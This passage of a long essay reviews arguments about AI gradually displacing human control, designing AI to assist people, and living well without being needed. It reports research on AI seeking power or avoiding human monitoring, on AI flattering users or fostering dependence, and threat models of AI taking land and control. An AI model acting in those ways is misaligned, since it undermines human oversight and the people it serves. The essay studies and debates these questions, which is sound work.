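All these pauses followed incidents in which AI behaved dangerously, which gave each company its own reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits and official investigations. Gradual disempowerment may never produce such an incident. No company paused because its AI was doing too much of its employees' work, and Anthropic published the 26 per cent figure five days after its chief executive asked for a slower pace.

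Law is a better protection because it binds every competitor at once. A legislature can keep people in a role that the market would take from them, but only for as long as it chooses to, and Utah has already waived its rule on prescribers for the acne pilot. Kulveit and colleagues argue that limits on AI in general are also hard to maintain. Firms have more reason to evade a limit the more money it costs them, and a country that imposes one alone may fall behind those that don't. They regard such limits mostly as ways to gain time.

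### Owners and voters

Many critics accept that AI may replace most workers but deny that humanity would lose control, because people would still own the machines and have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners, says that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. In an interview with David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Rob Wiblin put a similar objection to him, that if people own all the AI, its profits will make them richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud agreed that people should try to set up protections of this kind.

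In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers write, a critic asked for a plausible story in which nobody benefits. The critic argued that shareholders often know little about what their companies do but still receive the profits, and that if ordinary people were starving while the economy served machines, a politician could win an election by promising to stop it. The critic thought power was more likely to end up with a few shareholders or dictators than with AI. A co-author of the paper was sympathetic to much of this, but could imagine serious disempowerment even if the critic's assumptions partly held.

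The critic's outcome, in which the AI's owners keep control, would hardly be better for most people. Someone who has lost her job, and whose government no longer needs her, has little influence whether an AI makes the decisions or the forty people who own it do. But the two outcomes call for different remedies. Governments can address concentrated ownership by breaking up companies or giving every citizen shares, whereas distributing shares won't help much if nobody is really in charge.

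Legal power can outlast real power. Britain still collects its taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in the rates. A future parliament might likewise pass whatever budget its AI had drafted, because no member understood it well enough to object. But the British monarchy's loss of power was only partly gradual. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. People with armies took much of the monarchy's power, which resembles a sudden seizure of power by AI more than a gradual loss of human control.

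Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, even though the landowners started with most of the wealth. Many landowners stayed rich, however, which suggests that owning things might protect people against absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) disputes the hope that growth could make people so cheap to support that nobody would bother to take what they have. It argues that an AI with insatiable goals would still want the land and energy people use, however rich the world became, but concedes that AI may not have such goals. It also accepts that laws could protect people if they still bound AI after people had lost their leverage, but the critics need to show that laws would do so. People obey laws partly because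 courts and police can make them, so this protection depends partly on who will control the courts and police.

### AI on people's side

AI might also defend its users' interests better than they can themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the original paper treats handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. It argues that people are selfish, narrow-minded and often incompetent, so it could be a serious mistake not to hand control to an AI that reliably wanted what was good for them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that such systems could represent people when governments make laws too complicated for them to follow, though it doubts that people should accept being replaced altogether. For example, a tenant who has never heard of a planning consultation might have more influence than she has now if an AI read the proposal and objected on her behalf.

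Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates of this kind, but they doubt that giving each person a faithful AI would solve the problem, because people often harm one another in pursuing their own interests. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of them gave the example of several small states in an arms race. If each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might invent cleverer threats and make agreement harder. The author was unsure whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes more intelligent together.

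Faithful AI could also preserve existing inequalities. If the developer who wants to demolish the tenant's building can afford a thousand times as much computing power as she can, his AI may outargue hers. She may still do better than she would without any AI, so this is a reason to be careful about who gets access to AI rather than to refuse it.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) makes a deeper objection. He imagines an AI that acts in the best interests of all humanity and compares it to a conservator, whom a court appoints to run the life of someone who can't run it themselves. If the AI always decides better, people can either decide for themselves and live worse or do as it says. Krook thinks no benefit could make up for the loss of autonomy. He supports this by comparing people in such a world to slaves whom their owners called happy. The comparison doesn't fit the imagined AI,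 since slave owners exploited the people they claimed to care for. But as campaigners for disabled people insist, a person under a conservator has lost something even if the conservator is honest and kind.

Krook's objection makes the dispute about flourishing again. Someone who values influence only because it protects people's interests should be glad to give it up to an AI that protects those interests better, but someone who thinks people flourish partly by governing themselves should object even if the AI makes no mistakes. Both should worry about the transition, because people would have to decide whether the AI was trustworthy before giving it power they might be unable to take back.

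### What experts expect

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that people will gradually give up control to AI and die out as a result. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

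On average, the experts gave an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe from the concentration of power and 17 per cent from competition between developers or states, if governments and companies did nothing new. With practical and affordable precautions, those estimates fell to 11 and 7 per cent. The estimate for inequality and unemployment was also 11 per cent with precautions. The experts apparently think that governments and companies can restrain competition more easily than they can prevent the concentration of power. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

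These figures don't measure gradual disempowerment. The survey defined the concentration of power as power passing to particular groups or organisations, such as those that own powerful AI, so it fits the critics' fear better than the fear that nobody will be in charge. The $100 billion threshold is also low for a risk like unemployment, because it is well under 1 per cent of what the United States produces in a year and an economy could recover from losing that much. Saeri and colleagues add that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The experts considered only the period up to 2030, but a process that depends on people no longer training for their professions could take a generation.

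## The reply that AI can be designed to assist people

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will start to lose influence when employers and governments replace them with AI. Supporters of designing AI to assist people reply that engineers can instead build AI that makes people better at their work.

### From symbiosis to human-centred AI

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he used his working hours. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. For example, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their figures and then saw what he wanted to know in a few seconds. He also noticed that he had often chosen tasks by how much clerical work they would take.

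In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which computers would search, calculate and plot. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare events for which the program had no routine. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes pairs such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other.

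Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems that engineers had meant to automate fully but couldn't. The people left in those systems did whatever had proved too hard for the machine, and were there "more to help than to be helped". His contrast is a useful test of whether AI assists people, since "working alongside AI" can describe either arrangement. Software assists a radiologist when she asks it to compare this year's scan with last year's, but not when she spends her day labelling the images it couldn't classify.

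The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, had a similar aim. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he described tying a pencil to a brick and timing how much it slowed his writing. He suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would have developed different ways of thinking. In a version published the next year, he defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as well as they need to and solve it. With Engelbart's tools, understanding and solutions usually came together, but a chatbot can supply a solution without the user understanding the problem.

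*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on how people work with AI, describes Ben Shneiderman's "human-centred AI" as the fullest modern version of Engelbart's idea. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, founded its Human-Computer Interaction Lab, whose *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* summarises his aim as a shift from emulating people to empowering them.

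### Two scales instead of one

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank divided automation into ten levels. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest, it acts without regard to the person. On this scale, every increase in automation reduces human control.

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that automation and human control are two separate scales. A piano is low on automation and high on control, because people play it partly to master it. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, because nobody has time to decide whether to inflate it. A phone camera is high on both. It sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the user decides what to photograph, previews the picture, and can touch the screen to correct the focus.

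Shneiderman does not think every device should be high on both scales, but he warns against the extremes. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor, and Boeing neither described it in the manual nor taught pilots how to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people. Too much human control can also be deadly, so some cars test a driver's breath for alcohol before they start.

Shneiderman's most detailed example is a morphine pump for a patient in pain. The simplest pump delivers a fixed dose. A more automated one varies the dose according to the time of day and the patient's vital signs, but no sensor measures how much pain she feels. A third lets her squeeze a trigger when she wants more, then locks for six to ten minutes to prevent an overdose. He prefers a fourth, in which she squeezes the trigger, software calculates a safe dose for someone with her illness, and the pump provides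 the reason for limiting the amount. Hospital staff monitor hundreds of these pumps from a control centre.

The fourth pump is high on both scales because the patient decides when to ask for relief and the software sets the dose. For any single decision, though, more automation still means less human control. The more the software determines the dose, for example, the less the patient or her nurse does. Designers who want both automation and control therefore have to choose which decisions to leave to people.

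Designers who want AI to assist people also have to choose which people it assists. Shneiderman praises automatic lifts because passengers choose the floor and can see where the lift is, while firefighters can override it. He mentions that this design replaced the lift operator, who was left with no control even though passengers gained some. An AI that lets patients manage their own treatment without a doctor may likewise combine high automation with high control for the patients and still displace the doctor's judgement. Shneiderman's framework shows that automation needn't make people powerless, but not that those who used to exercise judgement will keep doing so.

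It is also hard to rate a system on either scale. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* rates a word processor with a spell-checker as low on both, whereas Shneiderman cites spell-checking as automation that preserves the user's control. He acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures. Until those exist, a company can describe almost any product as keeping people in control.

### Borrowed intelligence

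Some defenders of assistance add that people have never thought unaided. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as a *pharmakon*, or remedy, for forgetfulness. The word can also mean poison, and the king takes it that way. He predicts that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being wise. Socrates adds that written words can't answer questions.

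In *Intelligence as a human life form*, Ferraris (2024) thinks critics of ChatGPT are repeating the king's complaint about writing, and he points out that we know of that complaint only because Plato wrote it down. He argues that the human mind has always been "equipped" with sayings, practices and skills acquired from outside. In his view, AI is another such tool. It can't take over from people because it has no body, and therefore no needs, fears or hopes to give it purposes of its own.

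The king was partly right, since few people today can recite a long poem. But losing an ability can be part of a larger gain, and most of us think this loss was worthwhile because writing lets people follow longer arguments and check what others have said. Writing mainly took over remembering, though, and people still had to compose the speeches they wrote down. A chatbot can do the composing too. People can also give up their own reasoning to a machine that has no purposes of its own, as a doctor does if she follows her diagnostic system every time.

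The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further than Ferraris in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, arguing that some tools are literally part of the mind. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their best-known example. Inga hears of an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes everything he needs to remember. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's memory does for her. Their parity principle, quoted in *Extended active inference*, is that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside the head. If this also applies to AI, a person who reasons with an AI may be using their own extended intelligence rather than a substitute for it.

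But a tool qualifies only if it is reliable, trustworthy and accessible, according to *Enacting Media*. In the original paper, Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and believes what he reads in it without checking. Clark and Chalmers suggest more tentatively that he must also have accepted the information in the past, as he did when he wrote it down.

A chatbot on a phone is easy to consult, and many people always have their phone with them. It is less constant than a notebook, because the company that runs it can change or withdraw it. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days. A chatbot also mostly fails the fourth condition, since users ask it for things they have never known. That makes it more like a well-read friend than Otto's notebook, though it comes closer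 to the notebook when it only retrieves the user's own notes.

Under the condition of trust, a chatbot isn't part of the mind of a careful user who checks what it tells her, but it comes closer to being part of the mind of a careless user who believes it at once. By this test, the doctor who follows her diagnostic system without thinking has extended her mind further than she had when she questioned its advice. Whether a tool is part of someone's mind therefore doesn't settle whether it is good for her judgement. Philosophers also disagree about the test. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, some look at what the tool does in a person's thinking, while others require her to handle it physically.

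Clark's own view of generative AI is more discriminating. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems, so they should ask how to build good ones, and that they need to learn when to trust such tools. Research on the game of Go gives his optimism some support. Shin and colleagues (2023) found that after programs surpassed the best human players, professionals made better moves and tried more new ones. But professionals compete without a program's help, so they still had to think for themselves after learning from AI, which many workers who use AI don't have to do.

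A person's share in a hybrid system can also shrink. Clark once wrote that in extended thinking the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this passage to challenge it, and suggests that the internet also allows the reverse, in which machines do the thinking and people extend them. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes students who may use an AI's response to reconsider an assumption or ask a new question. It is reasonable to call the result their own thinking, but it would be odd to say the same of a student who only pasted in the essay title.

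### Why imitating people attracts more money

If AI can either help people or replace them, investors' choices matter a great deal. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study of young workers' employment, thinks too much money goes into replacing them. His essay *The Turing Trap* (2022) takes its title from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its answers could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that as machines get better at replacing workers, the workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. Workers whom AI makes more productive are still needed, so they can insist on a share of the income it generates.

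He also thinks that extending people's abilities creates more value in the end. He imagines Daedalus, an inventor in Greek myth, automating all the work of ancient Greece. Nobody would have had to herd sheep or make pots, but there would still have been no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most of what makes people better off today comes from work that no ancient Greek did.

Brynjolfsson gives reasons why researchers, executives and politicians nevertheless favour AI that imitates people. Human performance gives researchers a clear target. An executive already knows what a job costs and what it produces, so she can easily calculate the saving from automating it. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) explains that, in his view, cutting labour costs often pays sooner than creating new tasks for people. Taxes add to the incentive to automate. Suppose two companies make the same profit, but one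 employs a thousand people who work with AI and the other has no employees. Both pay tax on their profits, but the first also pays payroll taxes, and its workers pay income tax.

His remedy is to remove or reverse these excess incentives rather than slow the technology down. A government could, for example, tax income from work no more heavily than income from capital. Firms could still automate, but they would no longer do so merely to save tax. The tax change would do less to reduce the other two incentives, since human performance would still be a convenient target and cutting a wage bill would still be easier than inventing a new product.

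*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague, that researchers have tested it too little, and that economic history gives it only weak support. The usual example of augmentation is Amazon's bookshop, where Jeff Bezos gave customers a way to search millions of titles instead of building a robot cashier. Customers could do more, but many booksellers lost their trade. Whether Amazon augmented people or replaced them depends on which people one considers, as it does with the automatic lift, which replaced its operator. The paper also asks why people contest the automation of office work when they often accept the automation of manual work, and suggests questioning who receives the wealth that automation creates instead.

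Brynjolfsson's argument concerns income and power, which people can gain while using less judgement. A call-centre worker who reads out replies written by an AI may serve more customers and earn more. She is better off by his measure, but she uses less of her own judgement than when she had to work out what an angry customer wanted.

### What designing for flourishing would require

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) try to describe what AI would have to do to make its users' lives better. The paper's 16 authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, who write in their own names. They argue that alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm, so that a system can pass every safety test and still flatter its users or leave them dependent on it. They want AI that is safe and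 also actively supports flourishing, on terms that users and communities set for themselves.

Designing AI to assist people would require changing what developers reward. In a common training method, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred one. But people may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to one that helps them understand. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore want developers to follow users over long periods and find out whether an AI has helped them grow or made them dependent on it. They suggest counting the AI as successful only if the user finishes her task and also learns to do it alone, or to supervise it as an expert would. In the meantime, researchers could ask users whether they feel more capable and more in charge of their lives.

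Most existing tests of flourishing score an AI's reply to a single question, so they can't measure how a year of such replies affects a person. Zepf and Colley propose a benchmark that would assess whether an AI preserves its users' thinking, autonomy and skills, and the authenticity of their relationships. Neither paper claims to have a finished measure. Feeling capable is also an unreliable sign of being capable, since a student whose AI writes good essays may feel more capable every week without improving.

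The proposals are easier to judge as specific design choices. A tutoring system can give a hint before an answer, and ask the student to explain a step before correcting her. A diagnostic system can wait until the doctor has written down her own diagnosis, because she might never form one if she saw the system's first. It can then show its diagnosis and point out the test result on which the two differ.

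A system can also give a confidence level with its answers. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that a system that always appears certain becomes an authority, whereas one that represents its uncertainty leaves moral responsibility with people. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. If a system gives each of a set of diagnoses a 70 per cent chance, about seven in ten should be correct, or the doctor will learn to ignore the number.

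Shneiderman's principles include showing people what the machine is doing and letting them undo it. The National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems* (2022) adds that it is safer to let people decide how much control to keep for each task than to aim for full automation. For example, a doctor could let software schedule her appointments without asking her, but only suggest changes to a prescription.

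Designers can also leave some decisions entirely to people. For the old man with three illnesses, the system could list what the new drug costs, how much it is likely to help and how it might make him feel, without making a recommendation. He and his doctor would then decide whether it was worth taking. This protects their judgement only if the doctor has time to talk to him and the hospital doesn't penalise her for spending that time. Even then, people in their position might not notice a machine's errors.

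### Users who want the answer

Many people would rather have an AI that does the whole task for them. A student with an essay due in the morning may abandon a tutor that gives hints for a chatbot that writes the essay. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. A company that designs its AI to make users think may therefore lose them to competitors.

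Laukkonen and colleagues answer that people can ask for guidance in advance. The student might tell her tutor on Sunday not to write the essay, even if she begs on Thursday. They distinguish such guidance from goals that somebody else imposes on her. Asking in advance works for people who already want to improve and expect to be tempted, and plenty of adults pay for music lessons and language classes for that reason. But the student can open a different chatbot. A school can require her to use the tutor that gives hints, much as it can make children learn their times tables before letting them use calculators. Adults have no teacher to require this of them, and many would resent having one.

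### Who decides what counts as help?

Leo XIV's point that no AI is neutral applies to aligned AI too, because somebody has to decide which human values to align it with and how to rank them when they conflict. A tutor that withholds an answer, for example, reflects a view about what is good for the student. People also want different kinds of help. Someone who cooks for pleasure wants a recipe that teaches her something, while her exhausted neighbour just wants dinner.

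Laukkonen and colleagues accept much of this, and complain that a handful of scientists largely dictate the values in the leading models. They want many institutions to share that choice. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic recruited about a thousand people to draft principles for a model. OpenAI surveyed a similar number and changed some of its rules, but it rejected other proposals as too risky, so the company still made the final decision. Laukkonen and colleagues also imagine a market in which, for example, a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Such a market would spread power more widely, though it could also help a controlling parent limit what a child learns to think about.

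A designer who simply gives users what they ask for has still chosen a theory of well-being that philosophers dispute, namely that satisfying present wishes is the good that matters. The objection that designers must make such a choice therefore applies to every design, including AI built to replace people. It is most serious when designers say their AI will make people better, because they are then claiming to know more about how others should live.

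Designing an AI to leave every decision to people is also risky if some of those people mean harm. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on different sets of principles. One set described a virtuous agent with its own projects. Another described an agent subordinate to human authority, modelled on Aristotle's account of the natural slave. The subordinate models were the least inclined to behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as seeking power or avoiding human monitoring. But they were also the easiest to misuse for harassment, making weapons and similar purposes. The virtuous models resisted misuse well but became more inclined to the behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI.

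Del Pinal and his co-authors call the trade-off between obedience and misuse inevitable, but tests of one family of training methods on a few models can't show that. A developer might train a model to let its user switch it off but to refuse to help the user build a bomb. That model would no longer leave every decision to the user, however, and its developer would have decided which of the user's aims it may assist.

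### Is assistance only a stage?

Licklider himself expected the partnership to end. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most of what people then thought only brains could do, and he described symbiosis as an interim stage. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. Based on that estimate, Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He wrote that those years should be the most exciting in intellectual history, and that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

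Shneiderman's framework also allows machines to take over more control with time. He thinks people need a high degree of control over tasks they understand poorly, but that machines can take more of it as conditions become standard, as they have in lift shafts. He expects that drivers will eventually need to control cars less as cars improve. Assisting people can itself reduce the need for their control, because each time a doctor corrects a diagnostic system, she gives its developer an example to improve it with. Utah's rule for Legion also allows less review once physicians agree with its system often enough.

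Chess suggests how a period in which people and AI work best together ends. In the years after Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, people working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone. Today a player who overruled a leading program would usually choose a worse move. Medicine is much less orderly than chess, and a doctor knows things about a patient that aren't in the medical record. But if the only reason to have AI assist people rather than replace them is to get better results, that reason disappears wherever people stop improving the results.

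Supporters of assistive AI can reply that new tasks will appear, as they did after Daedalus's time, and that people will be useful for them. They would have to show that AI won't soon do the new tasks as well. A hospital might also keep doctors diagnosing so that they could take over if the system failed, though it could do that with far fewer doctors than it employs now.

Shneiderman's piano example suggests that people can have a reason to do something even if they are no better at it than a machine. Recordings have not stopped people learning the piano, because they want to play it themselves. But people who play for pleasure usually pay for their own lessons, while a doctor expects a hospital to pay her. Once she no longer improves the diagnosis, the hospital would have to justify her salary by what the work does for her or what her attention means to the patient.

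## The view that people can flourish without being needed

Suppose the hospital stops paying the doctor, and the state gives her a comfortable income for life. She plays chess, sees her friends and learns the cello. Defenders of the replacement claim think she has lost something important. Several philosophers reply that she may live better than before, and that humanity might too if machines did all the necessary work. They can accept Aristotle's view that flourishing is an activity, but they deny that the activity has to be useful.

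### Suits's argument for play

In Aesop's fable, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper plays and then goes hungry in winter. The philosopher Bernard Suits took the grasshopper's side in his dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978), which Research Outreach (2020) describes as a contest between an ideology of work and an ideology of play.

His case starts from a definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole, which one can describe without mentioning golf. The rules forbid the easiest ways of doing this, such as carrying the ball, and the golfer accepts them because they make the activity possible. The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits as saying that people regard it as irrational to add such obstacles to anything but a game. His definition is wider than ordinary usage. In an example from the New Statesman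 (2019), a mountaineer who would refuse a helicopter ride to the summit is playing a game.

Suits then imagined a Utopia in which machines supply whatever people want, every psychological trouble has a cure and scientists have nothing left to discover. Nobody there has to do anything, so anyone who acts does so for the sake of the activity. Building a house or proving a theorem involves overcoming difficulties that people in Utopia could avoid. A man who builds his own house when he could have one immediately has therefore turned carpentry into a game. Suits concluded that playing games is the ideal of existence, because it is what people would do if they had no need to do anything else.

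This conclusion is too strong, since Utopians could also listen to music or sit in the sun with a friend, and neither requires an obstacle. But these examples support the broader claim that people can live well without useful work.

Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of Utopia's downfall. The builders and scientists decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses made by people are better than those made by machines, denounce computers as enemies of humanity and ban them. Eventually everyone again believes that carpentry is vital work. Suits makes people who hold something like the replacement claim look foolish, but he also concedes that people might not be able to bear knowing that nothing depends on them.

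### Danaher's utopia of games

The Irish philosopher John Danaher thinks people could bear not being needed. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that the end of work can be a good thing, and the Dublin Review of Books quotes his claim that "the arc of human history bends towards the utopia of games".

Danaher sets out much of the argument in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019). He grants that many people enjoy their jobs, but he thinks employment as an institution is bad and getting worse. It subjects workers to arbitrary power, makes their incomes precarious and takes over their time and thoughts. With a basic income or something like it, people could do what they liked instead.

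Danaher also recognises, as optimists about leisure often do not, that machines able to do all the dull jobs would probably also be better than people at science and at relieving suffering, so people freed from those jobs could not simply turn to curing diseases. He therefore proposes that they leave such work largely to machines and devote themselves to games, family and friends. He adds to Suits's definition of a game that it must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no higher purpose. A pointless office job is not a game by this standard, because the person who does it still needs the salary.

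Danaher's best argument is about craft. A furniture-maker who has to sell twenty chairs a week may skimp on the joints. If he no longer needs the money, he can spend a month on one chair, and it will still collapse if he makes it badly. Danaher borrows from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre the idea that virtues make sense only within particular activities, so a footballer can be courageous just as a soldier can.

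This view works better for making things than for looking after people. The carer who learned how to answer a woman asking for her dead husband was practising on someone who needed an answer. She would have wronged the woman by turning her distress into a game.

People might also do nothing at all. Danaher replies that recipients in basic income experiments have not become idle. These experiments are weak evidence about his utopia, because the payments were mostly modest and temporary, and the recipients lived among people who still had jobs. Danaher also argues that idleness isn't always a vice, since an idle person is free from other people's demands.

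In Farsight's *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty objects that work holds societies together. A choir or chess club can do this too, but people choose their clubs and often choose to be with people like themselves. At work, a surgeon and a hospital porter have to get along even if they would not have chosen each other's company.

### The purposes that Bostrom thinks would remain

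Danaher's players still have to practise, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world in which even that is unnecessary. His *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review that Bostrom calls this condition deep redundancy and the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. Tiny robots could exercise a woman's body while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking French. She would not have to practise the cello to play it well.

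According to Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom replies with what he calls "five rings of defence". He builds up most of this reply in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, starting with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily because they associate it with drugs. He adds that people could take pleasure in something worthwhile, such as contemplating beauty or understanding a truth. They could also do things for their own sake, and give themselves artificial purposes by adopting arbitrary goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do.

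The last ring consists of purposes that come from other people and from shared traditions. Suppose Ben wants Anna to write his wedding speech herself, and Anna wants Ben to have what he wants. An AI could write a better speech, but only Anna can write the one Ben wants. Similarly, a family that sent robots to perform its rituals would no longer be keeping those rituals.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some of this gimmicky. One person could give another a reason to climb Everest by vowing to be miserable otherwise. That vow exists only to supply a purpose, but Ben would want Anna's own words even if she had plenty of other things to do. Bostrom's argument is more convincing for wishes like Ben's, which suggests that such purposes will last only as long as people keep wanting things from one another.

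The review also argues that sport would probably not survive. If a genetic test and a perfect training plan could predict to the kilogram what every weightlifter would lift, there would be little reason to hold a contest. The lifters could agree not to look at the predictions, but they would then need rules limiting what they know as well as what they do.

Bostrom thinks people would notice quieter values, such as honouring their ancestors, once they no longer had urgent needs to meet. Hammerton is sympathetic but points out that Bostrom never shows how to weigh these values against a loss of meaning. According to Thaddeus Metz's leading theory of meaning, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and loving what is good isn't enough. Bostrom offers a theory on which such love can be enough, but doesn't systematically defend it against Metz's.

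### The achievement gap

Danaher also helped formulate one of the main objections to his own view. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) judge an achievement by the value of its result, how far the person caused the result other than by luck, how much effort or time it took her, and whether she acted voluntarily. An achievement can be great without scoring highly on all four. Mozart's operas, for example, would be no less of an achievement if he wrote them easily.

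They argue that automation weakens the first three. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by software contributes less of value than someone who plans the route. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, didn't have to work out its winning moves and can't claim them as their own. Voluntariness is mostly safe, and might increase if people no longer had to work for money.

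*Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts the general worry about automation but replies that talk of achievement gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities. We need at least to distinguish a gap in a particular job from a loss of achievement overall, because a person who loses one outlet for achievement may find another.

In these examples, machines do some of the work, but the case is different if a machine merely could do it better. A doctor who makes a diagnosis without using the available AI still causes the result and still works hard for it. But her patient could have had an equally good diagnosis sooner, so she has added nothing to his health. Her effort also begins to look arbitrary, and Danaher and Nyholm deny that people can earn more praise by arbitrarily making a task harder, for example by digging a canal with a spoon.

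Chess passes this test. Its results were never useful, but Danaher and Nyholm allow that a result of neutral value can be an achievement if it displays some excellence. Its obstacles are unnecessary, but they aren't arbitrary in the relevant sense, because all players share them and, unlike having to wear a heavy coat, they bring out skill.

The Go champion Lee Sedol nevertheless announced his retirement in 2019, three years after losing 4–1 to AlphaGo. He said he would not be at the top even if he became number one. His victories over other people still met all of Danaher and Nyholm's requirements, but he had lost the chance to play Go better than anyone or anything else, which most players never had.

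Danaher, writing for the technology think tank IEET, drew on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account of why games are good. Hurka thinks achieving something difficult is good in itself, which explains why a chess victory is worth having. But he ranks such a victory below an equally difficult achievement with a valuable result. If Hurka is right, a life of games contains real achievements but not the best kind.

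When an AI could do better, parenting is harder to defend than playing chess because the results matter to a child who hasn't agreed to take part. Bostrom imagines an AI so good at raising children that parents would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting", as Cuthbertson quotes him. A father who wants to climb a mountain may turn down a helicopter, but wanting to nurse his daughter himself doesn't justify refusing a better treatment for her meningitis. If the value of a result doesn't depend on who produces it, the task should usually go to the machine.

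But some of what a child needs can't be separated in this way. If she wants her father to come to her school play, nobody else can satisfy that wish, and his attention is part of what is good for her. An AI could tell him what was causing her fever while he sat up with her. He would lose the achievement of working out what was wrong, but keep the part of caring for her that depends on his being her father. Some parents would be relieved, though others would miss feeling that their child was safe because of them.

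Friendship also survives in part. A machine can't make it true that a particular friend chose to spend the evening with you, even if it may give better advice. But if nobody ever needed a loan or a lift to hospital, people would have fewer chances to show that they were good friends. They might also prefer machines. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, mentioned a woman who still preferred to discuss her problems with him but would rather talk to an AI than to some of her other friends, who had therefore lost one way of mattering to her.

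### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone who plugged in would float in a tank and believe she was writing a great novel. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person and to be in contact with reality.

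If so, feeling pleased isn't enough for a good life. But the intuition isn't decisive, since a person may refuse only because she is attached to the life she has. If she learned that her husband and children had been simulations all along, she might not want to leave them.

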